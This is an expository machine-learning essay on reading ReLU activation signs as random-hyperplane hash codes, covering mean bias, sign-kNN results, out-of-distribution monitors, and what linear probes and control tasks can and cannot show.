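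In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) counted the distinct sign codes that occur on planes through the input space while networks learned to recognize handwritten digits. A network with N neurons started with about N²/2 codes, as N randomly placed lines would produce, and the number changed little during training. Lines that all pass through the origin would produce only 2N. The networks thus resembled collections of hyperplanes shifted away from the origin, both before and after training. The count does not reveal whether the shifts suit the labels, because it would be the same either way.

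### A mean that all inputs share

Activations often share a large component. If m is the mean of all inputs to a layer, each input is m plus a remainder x′, and a neuron computes w·m + w·x′ + b. The term w·m is the same for every input, so it acts as an additional bias.

It also makes all the angles small. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) measured a mean of length 0.85 in a multilingual model that turns sentences into vectors of length 1. The average cosine similarity of two independently chosen sentences is therefore 0.85² = 0.72, which corresponds to an angle of 44° and a Hamming fraction of 24%. Subtracting the mean brings the average dot product to zero, as for vectors at right angles, where half the bits differ. The mean depends little on language, since the English mean and the mean over ten languages have a cosine similarity of 0.97.

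The angle law still holds when inputs have a nonzero mean, but the hash needs more bits for the same accuracy. In the previous section's example, inputs had a cosine similarity of 0.5 within a class and 0.1 between classes. Adding a shared component that makes up 72% of each input's squared length raises these to 0.86 and 0.75. With 64 bits, the chance that the hash puts a same-class pair and a different-class pair in the wrong order then rises from 5% to 15%. Getting back to 5% takes about 160 bits.

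Language models commonly have this problem. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found that typical transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have average cosine similarities that would be very unlikely for random vectors with no preferred direction. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the mean generally grew stronger during the training of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. In a late layer, nearly every token had a positive cosine similarity with the mean, which was almost parallel to the most dominant direction in the activations.

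Subtracting the mean left values much closer to a Gaussian distribution. This is encouraging for the deflationary reading but doesn't test it directly, because the result describes how one coordinate varies across tokens, while the law depends on Gaussian behaviour across neurons.

The size of the effect varies a lot between models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and in models with activations this large, one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model, activations peak at 30 to 40, and it takes hundreds of directions to account for that much variance.

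A shared mean can be learned and useful, but it is the same for every input, so it cannot help separate classes. It only changes the metric and does not support the semantic reading. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) decoded the mean of a model's internal state into tokens and got the most common ones, such as "the", "and" and the comma. This mean seems to serve as a default guess about the next token. When the researchers gave a model a separate bias that could have supplied this guess, the mean shrank by only 6%.

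The drawback appears when engineers actually use random hyperplanes. In *Spotlight Attention*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hashed the vectors a language model uses to select the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. These vectors lie in two narrow cones, and random hyperplanes can miss a cone entirely, giving every vector in it the same code. The researchers scored each method by the overlap between the 2% of tokens it selected and the 2% that mattered most, where 1 is a perfect match.

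| Model | Random hyperplanes | Trained hyperplanes | Trained curved boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Training flat boundaries helped surprisingly little. One likely reason is that these hyperplanes had no biases, so training could rotate them but couldn't shift them into the middle of a cone. Training can shift a neuron's hyperplane if the neuron has a bias.

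### Correlated neurons and correlated bits

Copies of the same hyperplane add no information to a code, as the previous section noted, and partial dependence between hyperplanes also makes the Hamming fraction less precise. To see by how much, suppose we could redraw the layer many times and record, for one pair of inputs, which bits differ. If these outcomes have an average correlation c between neurons, then m neurons are worth

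m / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces 1,000 neurons to the equivalent of 91, and no number of extra neurons would raise that above 100.

Bits can also be correlated across inputs without making the angle estimate less precise. For example, 1,000 random lines through the origin cut a plane into 2,000 sectors, so only 2,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible codes ever occur, and the bits are strongly correlated from one input to the next. These correlations arise because the inputs have only two dimensions. Because the lines are drawn independently, the Hamming fraction still measures any given angle as precisely as 1,000 independent bits should.

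Acevedo and colleagues measured correlations across inputs in real networks. Their "binary intrinsic dimension" is roughly the number of independent fair bits that would produce the same distribution of small Hamming distances. *The dimensionality of the Hopfield model* (2026) uses the same measure and notes that it equals the number of bits exactly when the bits are uncorrelated.

When ResNet-18, an image classifier, was given larger and larger crops of photographs, the dimension rose at first and then levelled off, as if further pixels added nothing new. It kept rising for images assembled from unrelated patches. In a language model, the dimension per bit fell as a passage got longer, but the fall stopped where one passage ended and an unrelated one began.

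They call these correlations semantic, and the contrast between real and scrambled inputs supports that description. But the thresholds need not be meaningful, since a random-hyperplane hash would preserve the same correlations from the activations. The levelling-off for photographs also appears with two methods that use the real-valued activations, so taking signs doesn't cause it.

The two GPT-2 neurons mentioned above were on together for 18,259 of 500,000 tokens, 59% fewer than if they had been independent. Training may have made them alternatives to each other, but two random hyperplanes that face opposite ways along a dominant direction would also rarely be on together. When Balogh picked 1,000 random groups of neurons with broadly similar firing rates, 220 were more mutually exclusive than the group that contained these two.

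### When a covariance is not enough

Neurons can depart from the hash model even with zero biases and a covariance that favours no direction. Suppose half the weight vectors in a two-dimensional layer lie along the horizontal axis and the other half along the vertical axis. The weights vary equally in both directions, so the stretched angle is the same as the ordinary one. The inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are only 11° apart, and their codes would differ in 6% of the bits in a Gaussian layer with the same covariance, but in this layer they differ in half. The inputs (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) are 79° apart, and their codes would differ in 44% of the bits in the Gaussian layer, but in this layer they are identical.

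Such a layer has specialized neurons, and their signs contain information that the angles lack. Whether this helps classification depends on the labels. If the class depends on the sign of the vertical coordinate, half the neurons encode it directly. If the class depends on which coordinate is larger, the layer is worse than random hyperplanes, because (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) get the same code.

Guth and colleagues found signs that neurons specialize where their Gaussian model fit poorly. The model became less accurate as networks got narrower, and it was inadequate for ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, at the widths people use in practice. They connect this failure with other researchers' reports of neurons in ImageNet-trained networks that respond to recognizable things, and they suggest using a mixture of several Gaussians instead. Each group of neurons would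 have its own covariance and its own version of the angle law, and the expected Hamming fraction would be the average over the groups. Training would determine what each group responds to, but neurons within a group would still be interchangeable random draws.

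## Class clusters and nearest neighbours in sign codes

He and colleagues found class clusters in ordinary image classifiers, trained only to output the right label and not to produce useful codes. They recorded the signs of all the ReLU neurons in each network and described two properties of the resulting codes.

The first, which they call determinism, is that almost every training example has a code of its own. They measure it with the redundancy ratio:

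(number of examples − number of distinct codes) / number of examples

If 1,000 images have 990 distinct codes, for example, the ratio is 0.01. It was close to zero for almost all the trained networks.

The second property, categorization, is that examples of the same class have similar codes and examples of different classes have dissimilar ones. He and colleagues tested this with three simple algorithms that took only the codes as input: sign-kNN, logistic regression (a kind of linear probe) and K-means. K-means sorts examples into a chosen number of groups, here ten, by repeatedly moving each example to the group with the nearest average. It doesn't use labels, so the researchers labelled the groups afterwards, choosing the labels that made the accuracy highest.

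They ran K-means and sign-kNN on five convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

| Network | Sign-kNN accuracy | K-means accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

The DenseNet result shows how much the two tests differ. Sign-kNN only needs an image's few nearest neighbours to have the right label, while K-means needs each class to form one compact group. If K-means merged three pairs of digits and split some of the others, its accuracy would be about 70% even if nearly every image had neighbours with the right label.

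MNIST is an easy dataset. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, He and colleagues used simpler, fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Sign-kNN and logistic regression reached only about 50% accuracy, similar to that of the networks themselves.

The researchers also varied the conditions:

- **Width.** As they widened a single hidden layer from 3 to 100 neurons on MNIST, the redundancy ratio fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Sign-kNN accuracy rose from about 25% to over 90%.
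- **Layer.** In networks with five hidden layers of 40 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, the first layer gave almost every image a unique code, but these codes predicted the class poorly. In later layers, more images shared a code and the accuracy improved. The last layer alone did about as well as all five together.
- **Label noise.** Both properties became weaker, but did not disappear, when 10%, 20% or 30% of the MNIST training images had random labels.

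### What the angle law predicts

Determinism is what any long hash would produce. With m independent random hyperplanes, two inputs at angle θ get exactly the same code with probability

(1 − θ/π)ᵐ

With random hyperplanes, two inputs 30° apart have about a 1 in 80 million chance of sharing the same 100-bit code. Unique codes are therefore not evidence of learning, and He and colleagues also found them in an untrained network. Three neurons can produce at most eight codes, so the redundancy ratio for MNIST's 60,000 training images must be at least 0.9998, whatever the neurons respond to.

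The same formula explains why redundancy and accuracy rise together in later layers. In a layer of 40 neurons, two inputs 60° apart share a code about once in 11 million draws of the hyperplanes, but two inputs 5° apart share one 32% of the time. If each layer brings inputs of the same class closer together in angle, their codes will match more often and predict the class better.

This pattern fits the weak form but counts against the strong form on CIFAR-10. The first layer's neurons act directly on the pixels, so if the angles between raw images were enough, its codes should have worked about as well as the last layer's. Code length can't explain the difference, because both layers had 40 neurons.

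We can see why width helps by reusing the earlier example, where the cosine similarity is 0.5 within a class and 0.1 between classes. A random hyperplane gives two inputs the same bit with probability 0.667 if they share a class and 0.532 if they don't. With 5,000 training examples of each class, as in CIFAR-10, we can count how many have exactly the same code as a new input.

| Bits | Expected matches from the input's own class | Expected matches from each other class |
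|---|---|---|
| 4 | 988 | 400 |
| 8 | 195 | 32 |
| 16 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

Each extra bit multiplies the ratio between the two columns by 0.667/0.532, or about 1.25. With 8 bits the right class outnumbers each of the others by six to one on average, and with 16 bits by 37 to one. Exact matches become rare in longer codes, but the nearest codes are still more likely to come from the right class than from any other, for the same reason. K-means benefits too, because the squared Euclidean distance between two strings of zeros and ones is the number of bits in which they differ.

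Real networks need more bits than this because their angles vary from pair to pair. He and colleagues trained a separate network at each width, so their wider networks may have had better angles as well as more bits. The calculation shows that more bits alone would be enough to produce the trend, but not how much of the improvement came from them.

Label noise can affect the codes only through what the network learns. When 30% of the labels are random, about 73% of all labels are still correct, because a random label is right one time in ten. Training therefore still strongly favours grouping the digits by class, so one would expect a mild deterioration.

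In an experiment by He and colleagues, networks trained on MNIST had a redundancy ratio above 0.8 on random points from a ball of radius 1. The researchers attribute this to learned boundaries, arguing that training shrinks the regions with a single code around real data but hardly changes them elsewhere. Biases may explain much of the result more simply. The researchers considered the random points comparable in scale to the images, but an MNIST image with pixel values from 0 to 1 typically has a length of about 9, while no point in the ball is longer than 1. Biases are the same for every input, and they decide many of the signs when inputs are this short.

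### The sign gap

Göring and colleagues used a more demanding test. They checked whether sign-kNN with 15 neighbours, using only the signs of the last hidden layer, could match the accuracy of the whole network. The sign gap is the absolute difference between the error rates of sign-kNN and the network.

They measured it in two collections of networks. The first was 353 networks of many widths and depths, all using SiLU activations and trained on CIFAR-10. The gap was substantial in shallow or narrow networks and fell below 0.03 (three percentage points) once a network was both wide and deep enough.

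The second collection had 540 networks of fixed, fairly large sizes. It covered three architectures (fully connected networks, ResNet-18 and vision transformers), four activation functions, three datasets and five training-set sizes, with three random starts for each combination. Sign-kNN's accuracy stayed close to the network's own throughout, with no systematic difference between architectures, activation functions or datasets.

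Last-layer codes vary widely in length. The fully connected networks in the second collection had 1,024 neurons per layer, so their codes had 1,024 bits. For the vision transformers, Göring and colleagues joined the signs from every position in the sequence, giving 16,640 bits for a CIFAR image, although the network's classifier uses only the 256 numbers at one position. In the ResNets, each bit was the majority sign in one quarter of a feature map.

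The deflationary reading predicts that the gap closes only when a network is both deep and wide. Depth lets the network form angles that separate the classes, and width provides enough bits to measure them. In a wide but shallow network, the extra bits would only give a more accurate estimate of angles that separate the classes poorly.

There is an exception to the trend in the appendix's check of whether the number of voters matters. The check used three fully connected networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

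| Neurons per layer | Hidden layers | Network accuracy | Sign-kNN, 1 neighbour | Sign-kNN, 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 81.7% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 82.6% | 77.7% | 78.0% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 83.0% | 82.3% | 82.6% |

The number of neighbours made little difference. But with eight layers, the narrower network had a much smaller gap than the wider one, even though the wider network's sign codes have four times as many bits and should measure the same angles better. Göring and colleagues describe the wider network as close to the transition between a large gap and a small one.

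They also found that in SVHN networks with at least 512 neurons per layer, most neurons can end up on for nearly all inputs or off for nearly all of them. This is a possible cause, since a 1,024-bit code may then contain far fewer useful bits, but it doesn't explain why the ten-layer network did so well.

Sign-kNN and the network can also make different predictions when the sign gap is small. Two classifiers that are each 80% accurate have a gap of zero, but they can disagree on as many as 40% of the inputs if they make their mistakes on different ones.

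### Neural collapse

Sign-kNN would succeed trivially under neural collapse, which often occurs when training continues long after a classifier has fitted its training set. The last-layer activations of each class converge to a single point, the class mean, and the class means spread out until they are all equally far apart, at the widest possible angle.

With ten classes, any two class means end up 96° apart, measured from the overall mean. If we subtracted the overall mean and applied random hyperplanes, inputs of the same class would get identical codes and inputs of different classes would differ in about 54% of their bits, so almost any code would reveal the class.

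Göring and colleagues found that fully connected networks trained on SVHN were far from collapse. In most of them, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation in the activations was above 1, whereas a ratio below 0.1 would indicate collapse. Assigning each image to the nearest class mean was at most 60–70% accurate, compared with about 80% for the networks themselves. The sign codes still predicted the classes well.

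This is good evidence that sign-kNN doesn't need neural collapse, at least in these networks. The researchers did not report the same measurements for the ResNets or vision transformers. They trained the ResNets to 99.5% training accuracy, so those networks may have been closer to collapse.

However, angles can separate classes well before their activations collapse, so the absence of collapse is not evidence against the weak form. In the example with cosine similarities of 0.5 and 0.1, if all the vectors have length 1 and there are ten classes, the variance is 0.5 within classes and 0.36 between them. The ratio of 1.4 is far from collapse by this measure, yet 256 random hyperplanes almost never put pairs with these similarities in the wrong order.

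The poor result for class means also does not show that the continuous activations contain less information than their signs, because the class-mean method compares an image with ten averages, while sign-kNN compares it with thousands of individual examples. SVHN includes light digits on dark backgrounds and dark digits on light ones. If the activations for these form separate groups within a class, the average may resemble neither, but a nearest-neighbour method could still find examples from the right group, whether it used signs or angles.

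Göring and colleagues also report high "sign purity", the fraction of training images whose code never occurs in another class. A code that belongs to a single image can't occur in another class. If the measure counts such codes as pure, a long random hash would score almost perfectly even with shuffled labels.

### The missing comparison

A small sign gap cannot show whether signs do better than angles. Testing that would require running nearest-neighbour classification on the same layer's continuous activations, using cosine similarity. If this worked equally well, the signs would have added nothing to the angles.

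Neither paper reports this comparison, even in its appendices, and neither applies random hyperplanes to the continuous activations. He et al. compare their results only with the accuracy of the networks. Göring et al. do use random hyperplanes, but only to shorten the sign codes, and they give no accuracy for the shortened codes. Their only classifier based on distances between continuous activations uses class means.

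*Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) provides some indirect evidence. It takes the signs of the outputs of two networks, trained with SimCLR and MoCo-v2. Both methods train a network without labels to give two altered versions of the same photograph a high cosine similarity, and different photographs a low one. The training objective therefore depends only on the angles between outputs. Applying the same random rotation to all the outputs would leave the objective unchanged but flip about half of the signs, so the objective gives no reason to place any particular threshold at a class boundary.

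The signs should then behave much like a random-hyperplane hash of learned angles. Park and colleagues used 128 signs per image to search CIFAR-10 for photographs of the same class. They scored the results by mean average precision, which is 100 when every photograph of the right class comes first and about 10 for a random order.

| Method | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| DeepBit, designed to produce codes | 25.3 |
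| SSDH, designed to produce codes | 26.0 |
| DistillHash, designed to produce codes | 29.0 |
| Signs of MoCo-v2 outputs | 32.3 |
| Signs of SimCLR outputs | 34.2 |

Park and colleagues suggest that the two angle-based methods outperformed the others because they alter the training photographs so heavily. Whatever the reason, codes can reflect classes fairly well when training has shaped only the angles. The researchers' own method trains the code directly to remain recognizable after random bit flips, and it did better than all five. Thresholds may therefore be worth training, though ordinary classifiers are not trained with such an objective.

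### Distance from the training codes as a warning

Engineers also use sign codes to detect inputs unlike the training data. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) proposes a monitor for systems such as self-driving cars. It stores the codes of all the training images that the network classified correctly. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor warns if the image's code differs from every stored code of that class by more than a chosen number of bits. Cheng and colleagues justify this by interpreting each bit as the presence or absence of a high-level feature.

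The monitor was tested on 40 neurons of an MNIST network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. With no tolerance, it flagged 7.7% of the images, and the network had misclassified 11% of those. With a tolerance of two bits, it flagged 0.6%, of which 32% were misclassified. These figures imply that the monitor caught about 69% of the network's mistakes with no tolerance and about 16% with the two-bit tolerance.

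The angle law could explain this without relying on features. Two bits out of 40 correspond to an angle of 9°, so a warning means roughly that no correctly classified training image of that class lies within 9° of the new one. An image that points in an unfamiliar direction would trigger a warning whether or not any single bit had a meaning. Networks are plausibly more likely to misclassify such images.

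Short codes make outliers look less unusual than they are. Suppose an outlier is 84° from each of 60,000 training examples. With 40 random hyperplanes, it should differ from a typical example in about 19 bits. But with so many examples, one or two will probably differ from it in six bits or fewer, as if they were at most 27° away. A longer code reduces this error.

Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, use the distance to the nearest training code directly as an anomaly score, and report that this outperforms earlier detectors. In convolutional layers, they reduce each channel to one number, usually its maximum, and compare that number with a percentile instead of zero, so the bits are not quite signs. They use sample outliers to choose the layers and the percentile.

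The best percentile depends on the outliers, as *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (2023) shows for one layer of a network trained on pictures of clothing. With the thresholds at the 30th percentile, the detector told clothing from handwritten digits with 83% accuracy and from random noise with 67% accuracy. At the 90th percentile, these figures were 64% and 79%. Moving the thresholds thus changed which outliers looked far away.

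*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent detector that allows a rough comparison between signs and magnitudes. The detector groups similar training images and records the range of each measurement within a group. It treats a new image as anomalous if many of its measurements fall outside these ranges. One possible measurement is the fraction of positions where a channel's preactivation is positive, which depends only on signs. Others are the channel's minimum and maximum, which depend on magnitudes.

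The researchers tried each of these on its own, using the same convolutional layers. Each score below is the probability, in percent, that a random outlier gets a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary image, so 50 is chance.

| Measurement | CIFAR-10, very different outliers | CIFAR-10, similar outliers | CIFAR-100, very different outliers | CIFAR-100, similar outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
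| Fraction positive | 95.8 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| Minimum | 94.3 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 77.9 |
| Maximum | 93.3 | 89.7 | 87.5 | 75.8 |

Signs did best on outliers that looked very different from CIFAR-10 images, such as digits and textures, and clearly worst on outliers that looked similar to the images in CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. In the CIFAR-100 case, the detector has to pick out an unfamiliar kind of object in an ordinary photograph.

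## Why a linear probe can read labels from signs

With two classes, a linear probe on a sign code compares a weighted sum of the bits with a cut-off. The logistic regression that He and colleagues ran on their codes is a probe of this kind. A linear probe can do well even on random bits, if there are enough of them. Its success is therefore not necessarily better evidence of meaning than class clusters are, although a large weight on one bit may suggest that the bit represents something.

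Suppose four inputs lie on a circle around the origin, at 0°, 40°, 80° and 120°, and belong alternately to classes A and B. No straight line separates the classes, because the segment joining the two As crosses the segment joining the two Bs. Suppose also that three lines pass through the origin, at 20°, 60° and 100°. Each input gets one bit per line, which is 1 if the input's angle is larger than the line's and 0 otherwise.

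| Input | Class | Bits | Bit 1 − bit 2 + bit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | 000 | 0 |
| 40° | B | 100 | 1 |
| 80° | A | 110 | 0 |
| 120° | B | 111 | 1 |

A probe with weights 1, −1 and 1 classifies every input correctly. The lines can also be random. A random line through the origin falls in any given 40° gap with probability 22%, so with 20 random lines there is a 98% chance that every gap contains at least one. Although the probe is linear in the bits, it is a nonlinear classifier of the original inputs.

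### The kernel behind the probe

The share of bits on which two codes agree is 1 minus their Hamming fraction. By the angle law, this share approaches a fixed value as the number of random bits grows:

k(x, y) = 1 − θ/π

Such a function is a kernel, which means it measures how similar two inputs are and equals the dot product of their feature vectors for some choice of features.

A linear probe depends on the dot products between codes, which count only the bits that are 1 in both. A short proof in *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) shows that these dot products lead to the same kernel. On the circle used to derive the angle law, the half that gives x a 1 and the half that gives y a 1 overlap on an arc of π − θ, so both bits are 1 with probability (π − θ)/2π. Doubling this gives the kernel, 1 − θ/π. At 60°, for example, both bits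 are 1 a third of the time, and the kernel is 2/3. Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, call this the arc-cosine kernel of degree zero. Other arc-cosine kernels describe random layers with ReLU and similar activation functions.

The kernel matters because of how probes learn. If training starts from zero weights or penalizes large ones, the final weights are a combination of the training codes, a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …, where c₁ is the code of the first training example. A new input with code c then gets the score

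a₁(c₁·c) + a₂(c₂·c) + …

With m random bits, each dot product is close to m/2 times the kernel. The probe is therefore a weighted vote among the training examples, and an example's influence shrinks as its angle to the new input grows. *To go deep or wide in learning?* (2014) notes that with infinitely many random bits, the linear classifier is the same as a kernel machine, a classifier that uses only similarities between pairs of inputs.

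Classifiers of this type can be quite accurate. Cho and Saul tested their kernels on two sets of small images, where the tasks were to decide whether a rectangle was wider than it was tall and whether a white shape was convex. Their lowest error rates were 22.36% and 17.15%, compared with 22.50% and 18.63% for deep belief networks, a leading type of trained network at the time. None of the kernels used learned features, but some correspond to ReLU units or to several layers, so the results do not measure sign bits alone.

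In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht used the same equivalence in the other direction, replacing kernel machines, which are slow on large datasets, with linear models on random features. Their features were random waves and cells of random grids instead of hyperplane signs, but Hoeffding's inequality again limits the error. On a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 examples, the grid features had an error rate of 2.2%, the same as an exact kernel machine, and took 25 minutes instead of 44 hours. The wave features had an error rate of 11.6%, so it matters which kernel the random features approximate.

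In their survey *Deep Randomized Neural Networks*, Gallicchio and Scardapane (2020) report that networks that train only their output weights can, like fully trained networks, approximate almost any function if they have enough random neurons.

Random hyperplanes through the origin are less flexible than that because they give opposite inputs opposite bits. A probe's scores for x and −x therefore add up to the same total for every x, so it cannot put x and −x in one class and y and −y in the other. Biases remove this restriction. In *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, Cho and Saul (2011) derived the kernel for neurons that share a fixed bias, which depends on the lengths of the inputs as well as their angle.

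The concentric circles show how much this can help a probe. With random biases of variance 1, the Hamming fractions did not group the points by class. But neurons with negative biases are on for 25% of the inner circle and 40% of the outer one, while neurons with positive biases are on for 75% and 60%. With 1,000 neurons, a probe that adds the bits of the negative-bias neurons and subtracts those of the positive-bias neurons would easily separate the circles, even though every weight and bias in the layer is random.

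### Fitting labels that mean nothing

A probe can also fit labels that have nothing to do with the inputs. The three inputs in the first section had the codes 110, 111 and 011. Suppose we toss a coin for each and get "cat" for A and C and "dog" for B. A probe with weights −2, 3 and −2 gives totals of 1, −1 and 1, which match the labels if a positive total means "cat". We could fit any other labels too, by solving three equations for the three weights. In general, m bits are enough to fit any labels for m inputs if the codes are linearly independent.

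A probe can usually fit many more inputs than that. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways a hyperplane through the origin can divide n points in m dimensions into two classes. The points must be in general position, meaning that any m of them are linearly independent. The number of possible divisions is then

L(n, m) = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, m−1)]

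where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Other mathematicians had already proved this formula, but Cover gave a new proof and applied it to learning machines.

The proof adds one point at a time. Any labelling of the first n points that a hyperplane can produce extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some suitable hyperplane passes through the new point, since we can then tilt that hyperplane slightly to either side. Having to pass through a point uses up one dimension, so L(n, m−1) labellings extend in both ways. This gives

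L(n+1, m) = L(n, m) + L(n, m−1)

and repeated use of this rule produces the sum.

There are 2ⁿ labellings in all, so the share a probe can fit equals the probability of getting fewer than m heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This probability is exactly one half when n = 2m, and for large m it falls steeply around that point. With 1,000 weights, the shares are:

| Inputs | Share of all labellings that a probe can fit |
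|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 1,800 | all but about 1 in a million |
| 2,000 | 50% |
| 2,200 | about 1 in 100,000 |

By this count, a probe on the 1,024-bit codes of Göring and colleagues' fully connected networks could fit random binary labels for about 2,000 images. With the 16,640-bit codes of their vision transformers, it could fit about 33,000. These are upper estimates, because real codes may not be in general position. For example, a probe can't give different labels to two images with the same code.

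When the code is long, perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the signs carry information about the labels. The probe has to be tested on held-out examples, which it has not trained on. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, its accuracy on those examples will be about 50%.

Cover also calculated how often a new point is ambiguous, meaning that some hyperplanes that fit the training labels put it in one class and others put it in the other. For random labels and many dimensions, nearly every new point is ambiguous until there are more than 2m training points, and about a quarter still are with 5m. Real patterns tend to bunch by category, which Cover's calculation does not include, and this bunching lets a probe do well on held-out examples. Random hyperplanes preserve bunching in angle, so a probe on random bits can also do well.

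### Separation by a wide random layer

Real class labels are not random. If two classes lie some distance apart, a random layer can always make them linearly separable. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) proves this for ReLU layers with random weights and biases. The classes need only be bounded, with every point of one at least a distance δ from every point of the other.

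We first list a finite set of points from the longest vector to the shortest. For each point, we look for a neuron that is on for that point and off for all later points of the other class. Such a neuron can exist because no later point is further from the origin, so a suitably shifted boundary can separate the point from the later ones. A wide enough random layer will probably contain such a neuron for every point.

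We then choose the probe's weights, starting from the end of the list. Each of these neurons gets a weight whose sign depends on the class of its point and whose size is large enough to outweigh all the later neurons together. Earlier neurons don't push the point toward the wrong class, since they are on only if the point belongs to their own class. Ghosal and colleagues use the ReLU outputs, but this argument also works for signs because it depends only on which neurons are on. With bits, weights of size 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are enough.

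The required width is the weak point. Suppose there are N points in d dimensions, none further than R from the origin, the weight vectors have length 1, and the biases are uniform between −λ and λ, with λ at least R. The layer succeeds with probability at least 1 − η if its width is at least

log(N/η)/p, where p = R/(8(d − 1)λ) × (δ²/8R²)ᵈ

For 100 points with R, λ and δ all equal to 1 and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 75,000 neurons in three dimensions and about 700 billion in ten. Ghosal and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces d with a quantity based on the Gaussian mean width of the data. This second bound does not grow with the number of coordinates, but it is still exponential in the quantity that replaces d.

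These are worst-case guarantees, and real data may need far fewer neurons. The theorem also guarantees very little about new inputs. In the three-dimensional example, the guaranteed gap between the separating hyperplane and the nearest point is only about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. The theorem shows that linear separability does not require training, but not that a layer of ordinary width will make the data separable or that a probe will generalize.

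### Control tasks and selectivity

Held-out accuracy can be misleading when the same items appear in the training and test data. Most words in a test set also occur in the training set, so a probe can succeed by memorizing each word's usual label. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and trained the same probes on a control task. The control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears. A probe can do well on this task only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags.

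Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

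Adding a hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task but by more than 20 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain may come from the probe's greater capacity. These results are a good reason to prefer linear probes, but even the linear probe learned most of the random tags.

Selectivity measures what a probe can memorize from a given set of activations, not whether training created the information. The untrained network in the table had random weights but received ELMo's learned word vectors. Its accuracy was within 0.3 points of layer 2's, and its selectivity was well above zero. Hewitt and Liang argue that its lower selectivity indicates that words are easier to recognize from its activations, so the probe on layer 2 must rely more on properties that emerged in training. That is plausible, but it concerns continuous activations.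 A long random-hyperplane hash of layer 2 would preserve the learned angles, so a probe on it could also be selective.

Training made a clearer difference on the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. A simple probe was 79.9% accurate on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

Control tasks do not transfer directly to sign codes of photographs, because a photograph normally occurs only once. If every photograph gets its own random label, held-out accuracy on the control task is at chance. A more useful control would give the same random label to a whole group of near-duplicates.

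Barez and colleagues describe the method in their survey, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to test for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain are more likely to succeed, so a probe could do well by learning only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they had learned more than position.

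Other researchers object to the idea behind selectivity. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a pure memorizer would do best on a control task. They see no reason to penalize memorization, because it is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task. By selectivity it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, but another test indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot themselves encode random labels.

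A more basic objection from Pimentel and colleagues is that processing data cannot add information, so a network's activations contain no more information about grammar than the original sentence does. Likewise, a sign code cannot contain more information about an image's class than the activations, and these cannot contain more than the pixels. In this strict sense, training can only make class information easier to extract, not add to it. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that researchers try to measure how easy the information is to extract.

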